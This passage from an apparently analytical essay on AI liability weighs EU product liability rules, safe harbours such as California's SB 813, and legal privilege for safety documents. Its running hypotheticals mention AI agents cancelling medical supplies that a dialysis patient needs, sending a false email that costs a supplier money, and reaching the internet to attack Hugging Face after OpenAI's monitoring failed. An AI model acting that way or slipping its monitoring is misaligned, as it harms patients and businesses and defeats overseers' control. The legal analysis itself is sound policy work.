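If the dialysis accident happened in Lyon in 2028, with an agent first sold in 2027, the patient could claim under the directive, which covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The supplier that lost $80,000 by relying on the false email could not claim, because only natural persons can do so and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Hugging Face could not have used the directive either.

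The patient would claim against the manufacturer of the agent. The model's developer could also be liable if a defect in the model, as a component, made the agent defective. If the manufacturer was outside the EU, the patient could pursue its EU importer or authorised representative. The purchasing company would not be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the agent.

The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence such as test results and logs. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so the manufacturer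 could not just hand over millions of lines of logs.

A court must presume that the agent was defective if any of these applies:

- The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use.

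If the patient establishes a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. It can presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, but the patient must still show that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about broken safety rules may do little for victims of AI agents at first. The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses have not started yet, and they probably won't cover the purchasing agent. Frontier developers already have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a court would have to decide whether that duty is meant to protect an individual hospital patient, the same kind of question as in the sheep case. The patient would rely mainly on disclosure and on the presumption for complex cases. The presumption about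 broken safety rules would be more useful to someone harmed by AI software that broke the rules for medical devices.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter for a model whose behaviour nobody understands, although a member state may remove it. The manufacturer usually can't argue that the defect arose after the sale if a software update under its control caused the defect.

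The EU had planned a second law for claims that depend on fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Companies with financial losses, such as the supplier, therefore depend on each country's ordinary negligence rules and the access to evidence those rules allow.

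### Protection for companies that join a scheme

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards for AI. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would check the developer's compliance every year. In return, people harmed when a customer misused the developer's model could not sue the developer.

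Ball compares the developer to a telephone company, which doesn't have to compensate the people a caller defrauds. His proposed protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could not have relied on it after the attack on Hugging Face. The dialysis patient could probably still sue, because the purchasing company did not misuse the agent.

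The private bodies would compete for developers' business, which could encourage them to write lenient standards. Ball answers that the commission could withdraw a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But if one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to remove that protection from so many companies at once.

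California considered a broader safe harbour in SB 813. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version in which certification by a private body would have been a full defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The committee warned that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses that others caused. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

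Supporters of California's Senate Bill 813 wanted companies to know in advance what the law expected of them. Fathom argues that it makes little sense for jurors without expertise to decide whether a developer chose the right safety tests years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes liability protection as a way to encourage safety practices without heavy regulation.

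Legislators weakened the protection twice. They first replaced the full defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. Under the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the scheme's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. Joining the scheme is voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. The software trade group BSA opposed the bill even without the full defence, arguing that a state scheme was premature.

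### The same developer with and without a safe harbour

How these versions affect safety depends on what a developer gains by doing more than a standard requires. Suppose a developer's purchasing agents would cause $2 million of expected harm a year without precautions. A certifier requires tests and logs that cost $400,000 a year and reduce the expected harm to $1 million. The developer could also make its agents pause before cancelling medical supplies, which the standard doesn't mention. This would cost another $300,000 and reduce the expected harm to $200,000.

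The pause is worth having because it prevents $800,000 of harm. Suppose a developer is never liable if it takes both precautions, and victims can prove carelessness 60 per cent of the time if the developer leaves one out. The table shows what a certified developer would do under each version of the law, using invented figures for how much each version reduces victims' chances of proving carelessness.

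| Legal effect of certification | Victims' chance of success without the pause | Developer's expected damages without the pause | Does it pay $300,000 for the pause? | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | $600,000 | Yes | $200,000 |
| Some evidence of care | 50% | $500,000 | Yes | $200,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | 20% | $200,000 | No | $1 million |
| Full defence | 0% | $0 | No | $1 million |

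With a full defence, the developer does exactly what the standard requires, and the victims bear the remaining $1 million. The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on how hard it is to rebut. In a negligence case the victim already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that the developer was careful may change little. It would matter more if the judge told the jury to give the certificate special weight, or if the victim needed unusually strong evidence to rebut it. In this example, the developer drops the pause once victims' chances of winning fall below 30 per cent.

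Where carelessness is hard to prove, a full defence can still improve safety, but only if developers expect to pay more in damages than certification would cost them. If victims of an uncertified developer won only 30 per cent of the time, a developer that took no precautions would expect to pay $600,000 in damages. Both precautions would cost $700,000, so it would take neither. A full defence would persuade it to spend $400,000 on the certifier's tests and logs, which would halve the harm from $2 million to $1 million. But if victims won only 10 per cent of the time, the developer would expect to pay only $200,000 in damages and would not join.

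California's final rule seems better than a full defence for most AI agents, because a standard written this year will miss dangers that developers discover next year. If a legislature wants to offer stronger protection, it could limit that protection to the precautions a certifier has examined, as the Supreme Court in effect did with medical devices. The protection should also end when the developer learns of a serious danger that the standard doesn't cover.

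### Should candid safety documents stay out of court?

Fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from studying a danger, and it can also discourage the developer's engineers from describing that danger candidly in a safety case. American law protects some documents and decisions to reduce this problem. Victims of a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident in a claim for damages, although they can use factual evidence its investigators collected. Federal courts also generally refuse to treat a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness. Hugging Face therefore could not prove negligence just by showing that OpenAI has since improved its monitoring.

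Courts have been less willing to keep a company's own safety reviews confidential. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety meetings. The federal appeals court that covers California ordered the company to hand them over, partly because companies have good reasons to hold such meetings even if a court may see the minutes. Hiring outside experts through a law firm doesn't always keep their findings confidential either. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a court ordered the bank to give the people suing it a consultant's report on the breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the lawsuits.

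SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist can't use one to get a report from the state. The exemption doesn't by itself prevent a victim from asking a court to make the developer produce the same information.

Kierans and colleagues think that thorough documentation benefits careful developers in court. They cite research in the nuclear industry, based partly on discussions with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of risk management can reduce a company's liability. The argument makes sense for a developer that finds and fixes dangers. It makes less sense for one that would rather not pay to fix a danger its engineers have found, and victims most need the records of that kind of developer.

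A general privilege for safety documents would therefore go too far. A developer that used a safety case to get a licence should have to defend it in court, and victims could rarely prove their claims without test results and internal warnings. The argument is stronger for protecting the analysis a developer writes for an authority after an incident, because other developers can learn from an honest account of what went wrong. The protection should not cover facts or older records, and a developer should lose it if the analysis is misleading. Under this rule, Hugging Face could not have quoted a confidential analysis by OpenAI of why OpenAI's monitoring had failed, but it could have demanded the messages from late May in which OpenAI's staff discussed agents reaching the internet.
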